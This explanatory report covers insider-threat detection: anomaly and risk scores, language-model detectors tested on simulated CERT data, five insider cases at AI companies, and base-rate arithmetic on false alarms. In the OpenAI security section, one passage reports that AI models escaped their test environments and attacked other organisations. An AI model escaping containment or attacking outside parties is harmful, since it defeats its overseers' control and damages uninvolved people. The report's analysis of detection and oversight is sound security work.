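If Ellen's downloads followed a bell curve, she would have a day this high about once in 4,300 days. But her peers average 60 gigabytes with a standard deviation of 20, so the same download scores only 0.75 against their baseline. If the software weights the two comparisons equally, her score is about 2.1. If the company alerts an analyst at a score of 3, the same download triggers an alert when the software compares Ellen only with her own past, but not when it also compares her with her colleagues.

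Commercial scores are more elaborate but have a similar meaning. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how likely a user is to perform a particular activity, given the past behaviour of the user and their peers. A 10 therefore means that the activity is very unusual for that user, not that the user is almost certainly a thief.

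Some newer detectors use language models. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audits one kind, which writes out each day of a worker's activity as text. A model trained on workers with no recorded misuse then predicts the text piece by piece. Each piece's score is the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability, so a piece with a probability of one half scores 0.7 and a piece with a probability of one in a hundred scores 4.6. The day's score is the average of these. Like Ellen's 3.5, it measures surprise, but it can reflect the order of events as well as their number.

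When a score passes the threshold, an analyst receives an alert with some context. Microsoft acknowledges that an anomaly alone isn't necessarily malicious or even suspicious, and lets the customer's security team decide whether to investigate. In Ellen's case, the analyst might spend five minutes looking up her current project, learn that the new team lead had moved her to a larger dataset on Monday, and close the alert.

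Risk scores are less useful if the analyst trusts them more than the facts. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report on nuclear facilities, cites a large body of evidence that people over-rely on AI systems. It recommends that each alert list the specific behaviour that triggered it, separately from anything the software inferred. It also recommends that several people with different backgrounds review alerts, because software may treat cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour as suspicious.

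### Adding personnel files, tone and personality

Some systems also use information about the person to calculate the score, an idea with a long history. According to an earlier review described in *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), successful detection needs a combination of technical, psychological and organisational approaches.

Human resources records are the easiest to add, because the company already has them. *Insider Risk Management*, Texas A&M's guide to Microsoft's Purview software, lists resignation dates, performance issues and visits to job sites among the signals. One Purview template looks for security violations by users "near a stressor event" (Microsoft, 2021), which makes the critical pathway's stressors a software setting. Administrators can also set Purview to assign someone a minor, moderate or elevated risk level based on a resignation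 date alone, according to a Microsoft notice that the website HandsOnTek republished.

These records determine when the software monitors someone more closely. This is reasonable for departures, because someone about to join a rival has a motive to take files and a deadline for doing so. The product also limits scrutiny by hiding users' names behind pseudonyms by default and by activating the indicators that make up a person's score only after a triggering event, such as a resignation.

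But a boost like this can trigger an alert without any new conduct. Suppose the company multiplies the scores of people who have recently missed a promotion by 1.5. Ellen's 2.1 becomes 3.2, and the analyst gets an alert. A colleague with the same history who downloaded the same amount but didn't miss a promotion doesn't trigger one. This is a sensible use of the analyst's time if missed promotions make theft much more likely, but otherwise the company is just watching disappointed people more closely.

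Monitoring software can score message sentiment, the emotional tone of what people write, to try to measure disgruntlement directly. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) includes this measure in a simulated company with three problem employees. Jordan carelessly leaves a password or key in a code submission. Tasha is disgruntled, writes passive-aggressive messages and reads other departments' work tickets, but takes nothing out of the company. Jax copies code and files in bulk and emails internal data to a private address, while writing in a neutral tone. A system that ranked the three by negative tone would put Tasha first. Because the characters are fictional, the example cannot show how often tone misleads in real offices, but it shows the risk of treating a bad mood as a sign of theft.

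Psychological data has had the weakest results. Jurišić and Tomičić found several studies that used Big Five scores to weight anomalies, so that an unusual day counted for more if the person had a supposedly risky personality. In a related test by Angdembay, the language model's score was barely better than chance at telling an insider's days of misuse from the same insider's normal days when it counted only how hard the worker's profile was to predict (simulated personality, place in the organisation and calendar details). It did much better when it counted only behaviour.

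Behaviour is also hard to separate from the worker's profile. When Angdembay attached one worker's profile to another worker's day, the trained model became worse at predicting that day's behaviour. The same day can therefore look more suspicious under a different job title or personality. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since it is stranger for a payroll clerk to open model weights than for an engineer to do so. But an analyst who sees only the final score cannot tell how much of it comes from the job and how much from the conduct.

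Some vendors also give each person an overall trustworthiness score, based on criminal, financial and employment records. Baweja, Barr and Murphy doubt these scores because trustworthiness is subjective and there is too little data on real insiders to check them against. They call performance a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle for such systems.

### The simulated company behind most of the research

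To test a detector, researchers need logs in which someone has marked the malicious activity. Companies rarely share such logs because the logs are full of private and commercial information. Most researchers instead use the CERT dataset, a collection of simulated office logs from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData.

The dataset covers about 500 days of logins, web browsing, emails, file activity and use of removable drives. Every simulated employee has a Big Five personality profile. The creators hid a few insiders among the ordinary staff, following scenarios they developed with counterintelligence experts. In one scenario, an employee starts working after hours, copies data to a removable drive, uploads it to WikiLeaks and leaves the organization. In another, an employee browses job sites and then takes data on a thumb drive. In a third,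 a system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming mass email. In others, an employee searches a colleague's machine and emails files home over three months, and an employee on a team hit by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox.

The versions differ in difficulty. Version 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees, while version 6.2 has 5 among 4,000. Jurišić and Tomičić found that nearly half of the studies used version 4.2 and less than a quarter used version 6.2. They call the result a "performance bubble", because a detector that does well when one employee in 14 is an insider may do badly when it is one in 800. Studies also rarely reported how many alerts an analyst must read to find one insider, which is probably what a security team would want to know first.

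The choice of measure can make a detector look better than it is. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, trained a model only on normal behaviour, and Flynt reports that it reached 96.61 percent accuracy on CERT data. High accuracy is easy to achieve when nearly all activity is innocent. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), a paper on another detector, version 4.2 of the CERT data contains 32,770,222 activities, of which 7,316 are malicious. A program that never raised an alert would classify 99.98 percent of them correctly.

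Many researchers therefore prefer two other measures. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. The F1 score combines them into one number, which reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The strongest result Flynt knew of on version 6.2 was an F1 score of 0.89, from a language model trained first on general behaviour and then adjusted to individual users.

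### Two detectors from 2026

Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, used language models that had not been specially trained on insider cases. They split the logs of version 5.2 into overlapping windows of ten events. One model gave each window 17 risk scores for signs such as after-hours activity, use of removable drives and contact with sensitive files. Another model processed the scores in order and labelled each window malicious or benign.

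The best version of the detector caught 94.47 percent of the malicious windows with a precision of 48.55 percent, meaning that just under half of its alerts were correct. About 46 percent of the windows in the test were malicious, so a program that flagged every window would have had a precision of about 46 percent and an F1 score of 0.63, compared with the detector's 0.64. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about 86 percent of the harmless windows.

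Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that precision would be lower in a realistic stream of mostly innocent activity. Their detector scored 0.146 on a measure where flagging everything scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1, so it found some real signal, but not much. All the windows of activity in the test, including the harmless ones, came from the 99 planted insiders. The test therefore did not show how the detector treats the other 1,901 employees, which is what an employer considering such a tool would mostly want to know.

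One result supports using personal baselines. When the larger language model was used in both roles, giving it similar windows from the user's past cut false alarms from 4,490 to 3,447, but it also missed more malicious windows.

Angdembay's detector used a corrected copy of version 4.2 and a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The test measured how often the detector scored an insider's day of misuse above one of that person's normal days. Guessing would give 0.5, and the ordinary score reached 0.684. Counting only behaviour raised this to 0.851 and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. This is a good result for an analyst deciding which days of one person's file to read first, but it does not show that the detector would pick the right person's file.

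Angdembay also examined whether software can explain its own alerts. Researchers look inside the model for patterns of activity that are stronger on days of misuse, and offer these as the reason for a high score. When Angdembay removed five such patterns, the model's predictions of behaviour got worse, but no more on days of misuse than on matched normal days. The test compares removing the patterns with a similar edit that leaves them in place, and its result is sensitive to how "similar" is defined. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, a fairly small change in the definition, chosen to undermine the result as much as possible, removed most of the effect or reversed it. An explanation shown to an analyst may therefore be much less reliable than it appears.

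Flynt's simulation gives another reason to look beyond a headline score. Some of the ten language models he tested were equally accurate in their final verdicts but differed about a hundredfold in how often they flagged harmless activity. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee by phone and then logged in to the employee's account. The weaker models noticed the attack but blamed the employee.

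### Why planted insiders are easier to find

A detector trained on simulated data can learn the creators' assumptions about how thieves behave. In *Bridging the Gap*, their 2013 account of how they built the CERT data, Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that some of their simulation's cause-and-effect rules come from research and others are plausible but unvalidated. For example, when colleagues lose their jobs, an employee's job satisfaction falls and the employee becomes less punctual. Software that links lateness to insider threats in this data has found a rule that Glasser and Lindauer wrote into the simulation.

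Glasser and Lindauer illustrate the difference with removable drives. Researchers can use the data to confirm that a program finds the 0.1 percent of employees who use such drives most, but not to show that those employees are more likely to be malicious. The same limit applies to personality and human resources data. The creators let personality influence behaviour and wrote job hunting and layoffs into the scenarios, so an improvement from adding these signals would not be evidence about real staff. The creators also found their data much cleaner than the real data the project later used. The emails, which software assembled from words and sentences on chosen topics, were unsuitable for testing sentiment analysis.

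*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detectors on a harder simulation, in which AI agents played the staff of a technology company, a finance firm and a medical institution, each with 20 people, for a month. The agents held meetings, wrote emails and code, and in some cases carried out one of 15 types of attack. The detectors' average F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.99 on CERT data. The test was still easier than real monitoring because about a fifth of the log entries came from attacks. All the detectors also did significantly worse when the test activity differed from their training data.

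Using real people helps only in part. The TWOS dataset records 24 participants in a competition that rewarded both normal and malicious behaviour, and *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025) combines attacks that volunteers acted out over 30 days with simulated normal work. Volunteers steal files because the exercise calls for it, not because of a grudge or debts, and they don't risk losing a job.

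Baweja, Barr and Murphy conclude that AI should not be used to predict insider threats, because the events are rare, the data is sparse and a false accusation does serious damage. They would still allow AI to give information to trained staff who make the decision. They also warn that a detector with a high success rate in tests can fail when real insider threats are very rare.

This distinction between informing and predicting is sensible but hard to maintain in practice. "Ellen downloaded 75 gigabytes, about twice her usual amount" is information she could confirm or dispute, while "Ellen is at elevated risk" is a prediction, even if a human reads it before anything happens. By that standard, a risk level that software assigns based on a resignation date is an unacceptable prediction.

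### Why AI engineering looks like theft

The simulated CERT employees work in an ordinary office, but the normal work of engineers who train AI models would set off many of the same indicators every week. The first two columns of the table below come from the list that Alghamdi and colleagues used, and the third gives innocent work that could raise each score.

| Indicator | What raises it | Innocent example at an AI company |
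|---|---|---|
| After-hours activity | Actions outside the person's normal working hours | A training run crashes at 3 a.m. and the engineer logs in to restart it |
| Burstiness | Many actions in a short time | A script opens thousands of data files in a minute |
| File access volume | More file operations than usual for the person | An engineer copies a dataset to a different group of machines |
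| Change in file access | New types or locations of files | An engineer joins another project |
| Sensitive file access | Contact with restricted or valuable files | A safety researcher tests an unreleased model |
| External domains | Connections to unfamiliar sites | An engineer downloads a new software library or public model |
| Role mismatch | Actions unusual for the person's job | A researcher repairs a server because nobody else is awake |

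Size is the most obvious problem. If Ellen copied a two-terabyte dataset against her old baseline of 40 gigabytes a day, she would score 196. The bell curve is no use here, because she transfers little data on most days and a huge amount on a few. The software could learn this pattern from a longer history, but if she changes projects every two months, a six-month baseline mostly describes work she no longer does. A ten-day baseline, meanwhile, may not contain a single large transfer. Comparing her with her peers may not help either, since a research team of six can easily be working on six different things.

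New tools cause a similar problem. When a team adopts a different code editor or moves its training jobs to another cloud provider, all its members start to contact new addresses and produce unfamiliar logs on the same day. The detectors in Yu and colleagues' tests got worse under this kind of change, which is routine at a company whose methods may be out of date within months.

AI agents make it even harder to know what a baseline describes. Before going home, an engineer might ask an agent to find the cause of a bug. The agent reads the whole code repository, opens several hundred files, installs two packages and runs tests until morning. If it uses the engineer's account, the log shows a person working all night at an impossible speed. After a few weeks, the baseline mixes the engineer's activity with the agent's and describes neither well. If the agent copies something it should not have,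 an analyst has to work out whether the engineer asked it to.

A company can avoid much of this confusion. It can give each agent its own account, linked to the engineer and the task, so that the agent and the engineer have separate baselines. It can connect the monitoring software to the system that schedules training jobs, so that the analyst can see whether a copy was planned before asking anyone about it. It can also give more weight to where data goes than to how much of it moves. Moving two terabytes between the company's own machines is routine, but sending even a small part of the model weights to an outside address warrants a call.

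## What the known cases at AI companies showed beforehand

Five insider cases at AI companies are well enough known to compare with the theories about warning signs. In the best-known case, prosecutors say an engineer hid a recorder in a meeting room. A company that monitored only where its data went could have missed this. Another engineer stole trade secrets from Google, and a third allegedly copied files from xAI before leaving for a rival. Somebody at xAI rewrote the instructions of a live chatbot, and an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model.

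Judging whether anyone could have acted sooner requires knowing what access each person had, what signs were visible before discovery, who saw them, and what exposed the act. Only the Google case has led to a conviction, and accounts of the other cases come mostly from prosecutors and employers.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has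 not been tried and is presumed innocent.

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) describes Alfozan as an engineering lead on OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Such a job probably comes with wide technical access. But OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

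The alleged plan mainly required a badge that opened the building. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the conference room, where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. However well the company guarded its servers, a recorder in that room could capture the kind of research idea that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered hard to protect because people talk about it.

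Some of the alleged preparation left traces in OpenAI's own systems. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery. Prosecutors also say that before 28 September he repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, includes another claim from a court filing, that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.

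These traces look suspicious in hindsight, but in September an engineer looking up meeting rooms would have seemed to be booking one. Little data was involved, so software that counts gigabytes or opened files would have had little to flag. To notice a pattern, OpenAI would have had to analyse staff's questions to an internal assistant and match them with corridor footage. That is far more intrusive than counting downloads, and an analyst might still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

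Other alleged signs were outside the company's view. Prosecutors say Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building a recorder. They also say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report. Many innocent engineers with a job offer and unvested shares would say the same.

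The two sides also disagree about Alfozan's planned trip to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say he was days away from absconding there when the FBI arrested him. His lawyers say he had bought the family's one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave there with their newborn son. He had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had an interview for US citizenship in November. Unusual travel is one of the critical pathway's warning signs, but a manager who approved the leave would have seen a new father taking time off.

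Forlini reports that an OpenAI team that specialises in finding surveillance equipment discovered the device during a sweep of the room. The team did not need to suspect Alfozan or know anything about his travel or friends. OpenAI says it then used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who had planted it. Sweeping a room for bugs barely intrudes on staff privacy, which makes it one of the easiest security measures to defend.

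OpenAI contacted the FBI and, at some point before the arrest, restricted Alfozan's access and placed him on leave. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room again and looked behind the television. Around the same day, prosecutors say, OpenAI's security staff found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification. Forlini calls his return a "continued breakdown in security". It may have been, but investigators may also have preferred to keep watching him, since OpenAI was already coordinating with the FBI about when to dismiss him and the footage from that day became part of the evidence.

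The espionage theory has held up less well than the recording charge. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Five days later, investigators were considering a charge of economic espionage but had not filed one, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

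Prosecutors say they have found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that these allegedly include dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. If that is true, the recording began weeks before OpenAI thinks the device was installed, so the sweep was less prompt than it first appeared. The earlier start could also weaken the defence's argument about when he bought the tickets. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, while prosecutors say their investigation is not complete. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

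### Years of warnings about OpenAI's security

Staff can also notice weaknesses in the company itself. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had been raising security concerns with top executives and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some thought afterward that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

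Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Some employees also worried about research documents on GitHub and in Slack, the company's messaging system.

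OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It said the shared repository does not contain the model weights. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, before anyone found the recorder.

The former employees who said they weren't surprised were interviewed after the arrest, so they may remember their earlier worries as sharper than they were. But five people gave similar accounts, and the August reassignment suggests that managers had come to share at least part of the concern.

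The warnings were about code and documents, so they still did not predict what prosecutors allege, which involves a recorder in a conference room. The closest connection is that an engineer on the product team could apparently use internal tools to look up where executives were meeting and whom they might see abroad. Any failure to act on the warnings also does not count as a poor organisational response under the critical pathway, because, as far as is publicly known, nobody at OpenAI had raised a concern about Alfozan himself.

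The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes another warning at OpenAI, about a different problem. Two employees told executives that the company was not doing enough to secure its tests of AI models. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Models later escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. No human insider was to blame for that, but the people closest to the work had again seen the weakness first. A company that wants early warning could start with the complaints it already has, which would not require monitoring anyone.

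### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding worked on software for the data centres where Google trains and runs AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential details of Google's AI chips and of the systems that let thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than two thousand pages of secrets to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023.

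While at Google, Ding also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company in China and became its chief executive. He kept both ties secret from Google. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google had a good chance to discover Ding's earlier uploads before he resigned. According to the 2024 indictment, the company noticed in early December 2023 that he had uploaded more files to a personal account while he was in China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He downloaded the earlier files to his personal computer apparently after this conversation, and less than two weeks before he resigned at the end of the month.

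According to prosecutors, Google searched Ding's past network activity only after it learned that he had spoken to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. The search revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google also found that its door records had shown Ding at work on days when he was in China, because another employee had helped him. That employee had seen something odd, but not necessarily a theft.

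The software had raised a useful alert, and the investigator had accepted a plausible explanation. An honest engineer might have given the same answer, and it would be unfair to treat every engineer who saves a copy of their work as a thief. But on the day of the alert, Google could have checked this one engineer's past uploads without intruding on anyone else, and that might have stopped the last download.

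Accounts of the case do not prominently feature debt, a grudge or a personality problem. The most likely motive is ambition, which is too common at AI companies to be useful as a warning sign. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* describes a ruling in which the trial judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, about 19 months passed between the first uploads and the alert in December 2023.

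In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage charges because there was too little evidence that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The theft conviction stands and carries up to ten years in prison per count. Ding was appealing it in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

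The US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four other Chinese entities that month, and some news reports still described him as a convicted spy. The difference matters to employers as well as to Ding, because the logs could show that he had taken the files but not whom he meant to help.

### Xuechen Li and the move from xAI to OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its chatbot, Grok. The company alleges in its complaint that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system in late July, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. By then, xAI says, he had sold about $7 million of his shares in the company.

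xAI presumably knew about the share sale, since its staff could not sell shares on a public exchange. But a sale of shares is a weak sign, because people also sell them to buy a house or to spread their risk. The resignation would have been a better reason to check for copied files. Some monitoring products start to look more closely when an employee resigns, and in this case such a product would have had to look back at least three days to find the alleged copying.

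According to the complaint, xAI discovered the copying about two weeks after Li resigned, when it reviewed logs from its security software. xAI also alleges that Li admitted at a meeting to taking files and trying to hide what he had done. If the allegations are true, ordinary logging was enough to detect the copying, but only after the files had left the company's control.

xAI then sued OpenAI as well, and failed. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case, ruling that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already revised its complaint once, and Lin did not allow another attempt, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not establish whether Li had copied anything.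 xAI's claims against him are therefore still allegations.

### Tampering at xAI and ByteDance

In the other two cases the alleged harm was to the company's own systems.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt early that morning without authorisation, bypassing the normal review. The person evidently had access to a live system or had found a way to get it. xAI did not publicly name anyone, so outsiders cannot know whether the person had shown any signs beforehand.

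Users noticed the problem first because Grok's answers were public and very strange. A subtler change, such as a slight bias in answers about one company, might have lasted much longer.

In an earlier incident, in February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without asking for approval, thinking it would help. The employee may have meant well, but the incident showed that one person could change what Grok told the public. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish the prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock. An effective second review would have stopped both changes, whatever the employees' motives.

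ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said the sabotage had not affected its commercial products and rejected online rumours of tens of millions of dollars in damage. These are the company's allegations, and it says the intern denied responsibility and blamed others.

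The intern is the closest of the five to Ellen, the hypothetical engineer with a grievance. According to ByteDance, he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and altered code to disrupt colleagues' training jobs in June and July 2024. That December, a paper with him as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, so poor performance, one of the twelve indicators that Greitzer and colleagues listed, is unlikely to have identified him.

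His colleagues could see that something was wrong with their work. An anonymous online account, apparently by people on the affected team, describes weeks of failed training jobs and says that he attended the meetings where they tried to find the cause. The account comes from people who were angry with him, and a court would need to test it. But it illustrates why sabotage is hard to recognize in AI research. Training runs often fail because of honest mistakes, so a team will usually look for a bug long before it suspects a person.

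### The signs compared

In all five cases, the acts or the preparations for them could pass for normal work, at least for a time. Engineers routinely look up meeting rooms, save copies of documents and change live systems, and their training jobs sometimes crash. The signs were also scattered. One might have been on camera, another in door records, and others known to a manager or a colleague, and nobody had a strong enough reason to combine them. At Google, someone did ask for an explanation but accepted it too easily.

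| Case | Access | Signs before discovery | Who could see them | What exposed the act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer's systems and office badge; no authority to enter the room | Allegedly, visits near the room and questions about rooms and executives; contact with a recruiter | Whoever checked the cameras and tool logs; the recruiter contact was private | A sweep of the room | Charged over the recorder; awaiting trial on bond |
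| Ding, Google | Confidential files on AI chips and data centres | Uploads to personal accounts; false door records; secret posts at Chinese companies | Security staff; the colleague who helped with the door records | An alert about one upload, then news of his talk to investors | Convicted of trade-secret theft and appealing; acquitted of espionage |
| Li, xAI | Confidential files on Grok | Allegedly, a large share sale, copied files and a resignation | The company | A review of security logs | Allegations in a civil suit; related suit against OpenAI dismissed |
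| Unnamed person, xAI | Grok's live system prompt | None known about the person; a similar change three months earlier | Managers knew of the earlier change | Users noticed strange answers | xAI named nobody publicly |
| Intern, ByteDance | Code and machines for training models | Allegedly, resentment over resources; repeated training failures | His team | Apparently, colleagues who investigated the failures | Allegations in a civil suit |

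The only psychological sign on record is the intern's resentment in the ByteDance case, and the evidence for it comes from the employer that is suing him. All five cases left a digital or physical trace, but in most of them the trace was of the act itself, such as an upload or an altered prompt. The clearest exception is the OpenAI case, where the alleged visits and questions would count as leading indicators if they came before the first recording.

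Colleagues apparently exposed the case at ByteDance, and no case came to light purely by chance. Deliberate security checks exposed the recorder at OpenAI and the alleged copying at xAI. Google's software detected one of Ding's uploads, but the company learned the scale of the theft only after it heard about his talk in Beijing. Members of the public exposed the change to Grok.

Prosecutors and employers prove theft with logs and camera footage, so that is the evidence they publish. They seldom need to show that the accused was lonely or bad at taking criticism. These cases therefore don't establish that digital signs are five times as common as psychological ones. A study as thorough as those behind the critical pathway might find psychological problems in these five people too. The list also leaves out every incident that a company handled quietly.

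Five cases also cannot show how common these signs are among innocent staff. To find out whether questions about meeting rooms and executives' travel are a meaningful sign, OpenAI would have to count how many other employees asked similar questions in the same month. If two did, the questions would be worth a closer look, but if two hundred did, alerts would mostly waste the security team's time and put innocent people under suspicion.

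## Why most people flagged are innocent

Malicious insiders are rare, so even an accurate test flags far more innocent employees than guilty ones. How many more depends on the base rate (the share of staff who are malicious insiders), the test's sensitivity (the share of those insiders it flags), and its false-positive rate (the share of innocent people it flags). An employer assessing a flagged employee also needs the positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of flagged people who are malicious insiders.

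In most workplaces, a test that catches 90 percent of thieves would be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. People easily mistake the share of thieves a test catches (its sensitivity) for the share of flagged people who are thieves (its positive predictive value).

### Three thieves among 3,000 staff

Suppose an AI company employs 3,000 people, three of whom are malicious insiders. It uses a test that catches 90 percent of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average, the test flags 2.7 of the three insiders and about 150 of the other 2,997 people. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the people flagged are therefore malicious insiders.

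Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the answer for any set of numbers. If b is the base rate and s is the sensitivity, the guilty people on the list make up b × s of the staff. Innocent people make up 1 − b of the staff, and a test with a false-positive rate of f flags (1 − b) × f. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the guilty part of the list divided by the whole list:

PPV = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

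The share of flagged people who are thieves is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8 percent. Even if the test caught every thief, that share would rise only to 2 percent, so the company has to reduce its false positives. For half the flagged people to be thieves, (1 − b) × f must equal b × s, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.09 percent. At that rate the test would flag fewer than three innocent people in the whole company.

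Detectors often do much worse than this. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on simulated logs. Both caught all four planted threats, but their false-positive rates were about 10 and 45 percent, respectively, and their average F1 scores were only 0.17 and 0.05. Newer models are much more capable, but they still have to find a few threats among a great many harmless events.

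### Repeated tests and second tests

Even if the false-positive rate is 1 percent instead of 5 percent, running the test every month would flag about 11 percent of the company's innocent staff, or 340 people, at least once a year. An innocent employee has a 0.99 chance of passing each test, and so a 0.99¹² chance, or about 0.89, of passing all twelve.

This assumes that the months are independent, so that a false flag in March does not make another in April more likely. But an engineer who often works at night will probably set off the same alert repeatedly. In the extreme case, the test would flag the same 30 people every month. Fewer people would come under suspicion, but those 30 would have to explain themselves twelve times a year.

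Adding indicators can also cause more innocent people to be flagged. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system with 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15. Matching 15 indicators chosen in advance would be practically impossible by chance, but because any 15 count, the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

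In a company of 3,000, that rule would flag fewer than one innocent employee on average. But if the company doubled the number of indicators to 2,000 and kept the threshold at 15, the rule would flag about 250. A security team therefore has to recalculate its threshold whenever it connects new data sources.

A second, independent test works much better than repeating the first. If the 153 people on the original list take another test with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, about 2.2 guilty people and 7.5 innocent ones remain, so about 22 percent of those still flagged are guilty. However, the two tests together catch only 72 percent of the guilty.

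In practice, two tests are rarely independent, because the same innocent habit can trigger both. If the first test flags late logins and the second flags late badge scans, an engineer who comes in at night to restart crashed training runs will fail both. If half of the innocent people on the list failed the second test for reasons like this, about 75 of them would remain, and fewer than 3 percent of the flags would be correct.

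Doctors routinely use tests in sequence, such as a mammogram followed by a biopsy. This works because the biopsy is more accurate and provides a different kind of evidence. For a suspicious download, the closest equivalent would be checking for a work order or a record of who requested the copy, rather than calculating another score from the same logs.

### The polygraph and 10,000 employees

US agencies have faced the same problem with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. The Council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. It expected real polygraph screening to be less accurate.

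| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
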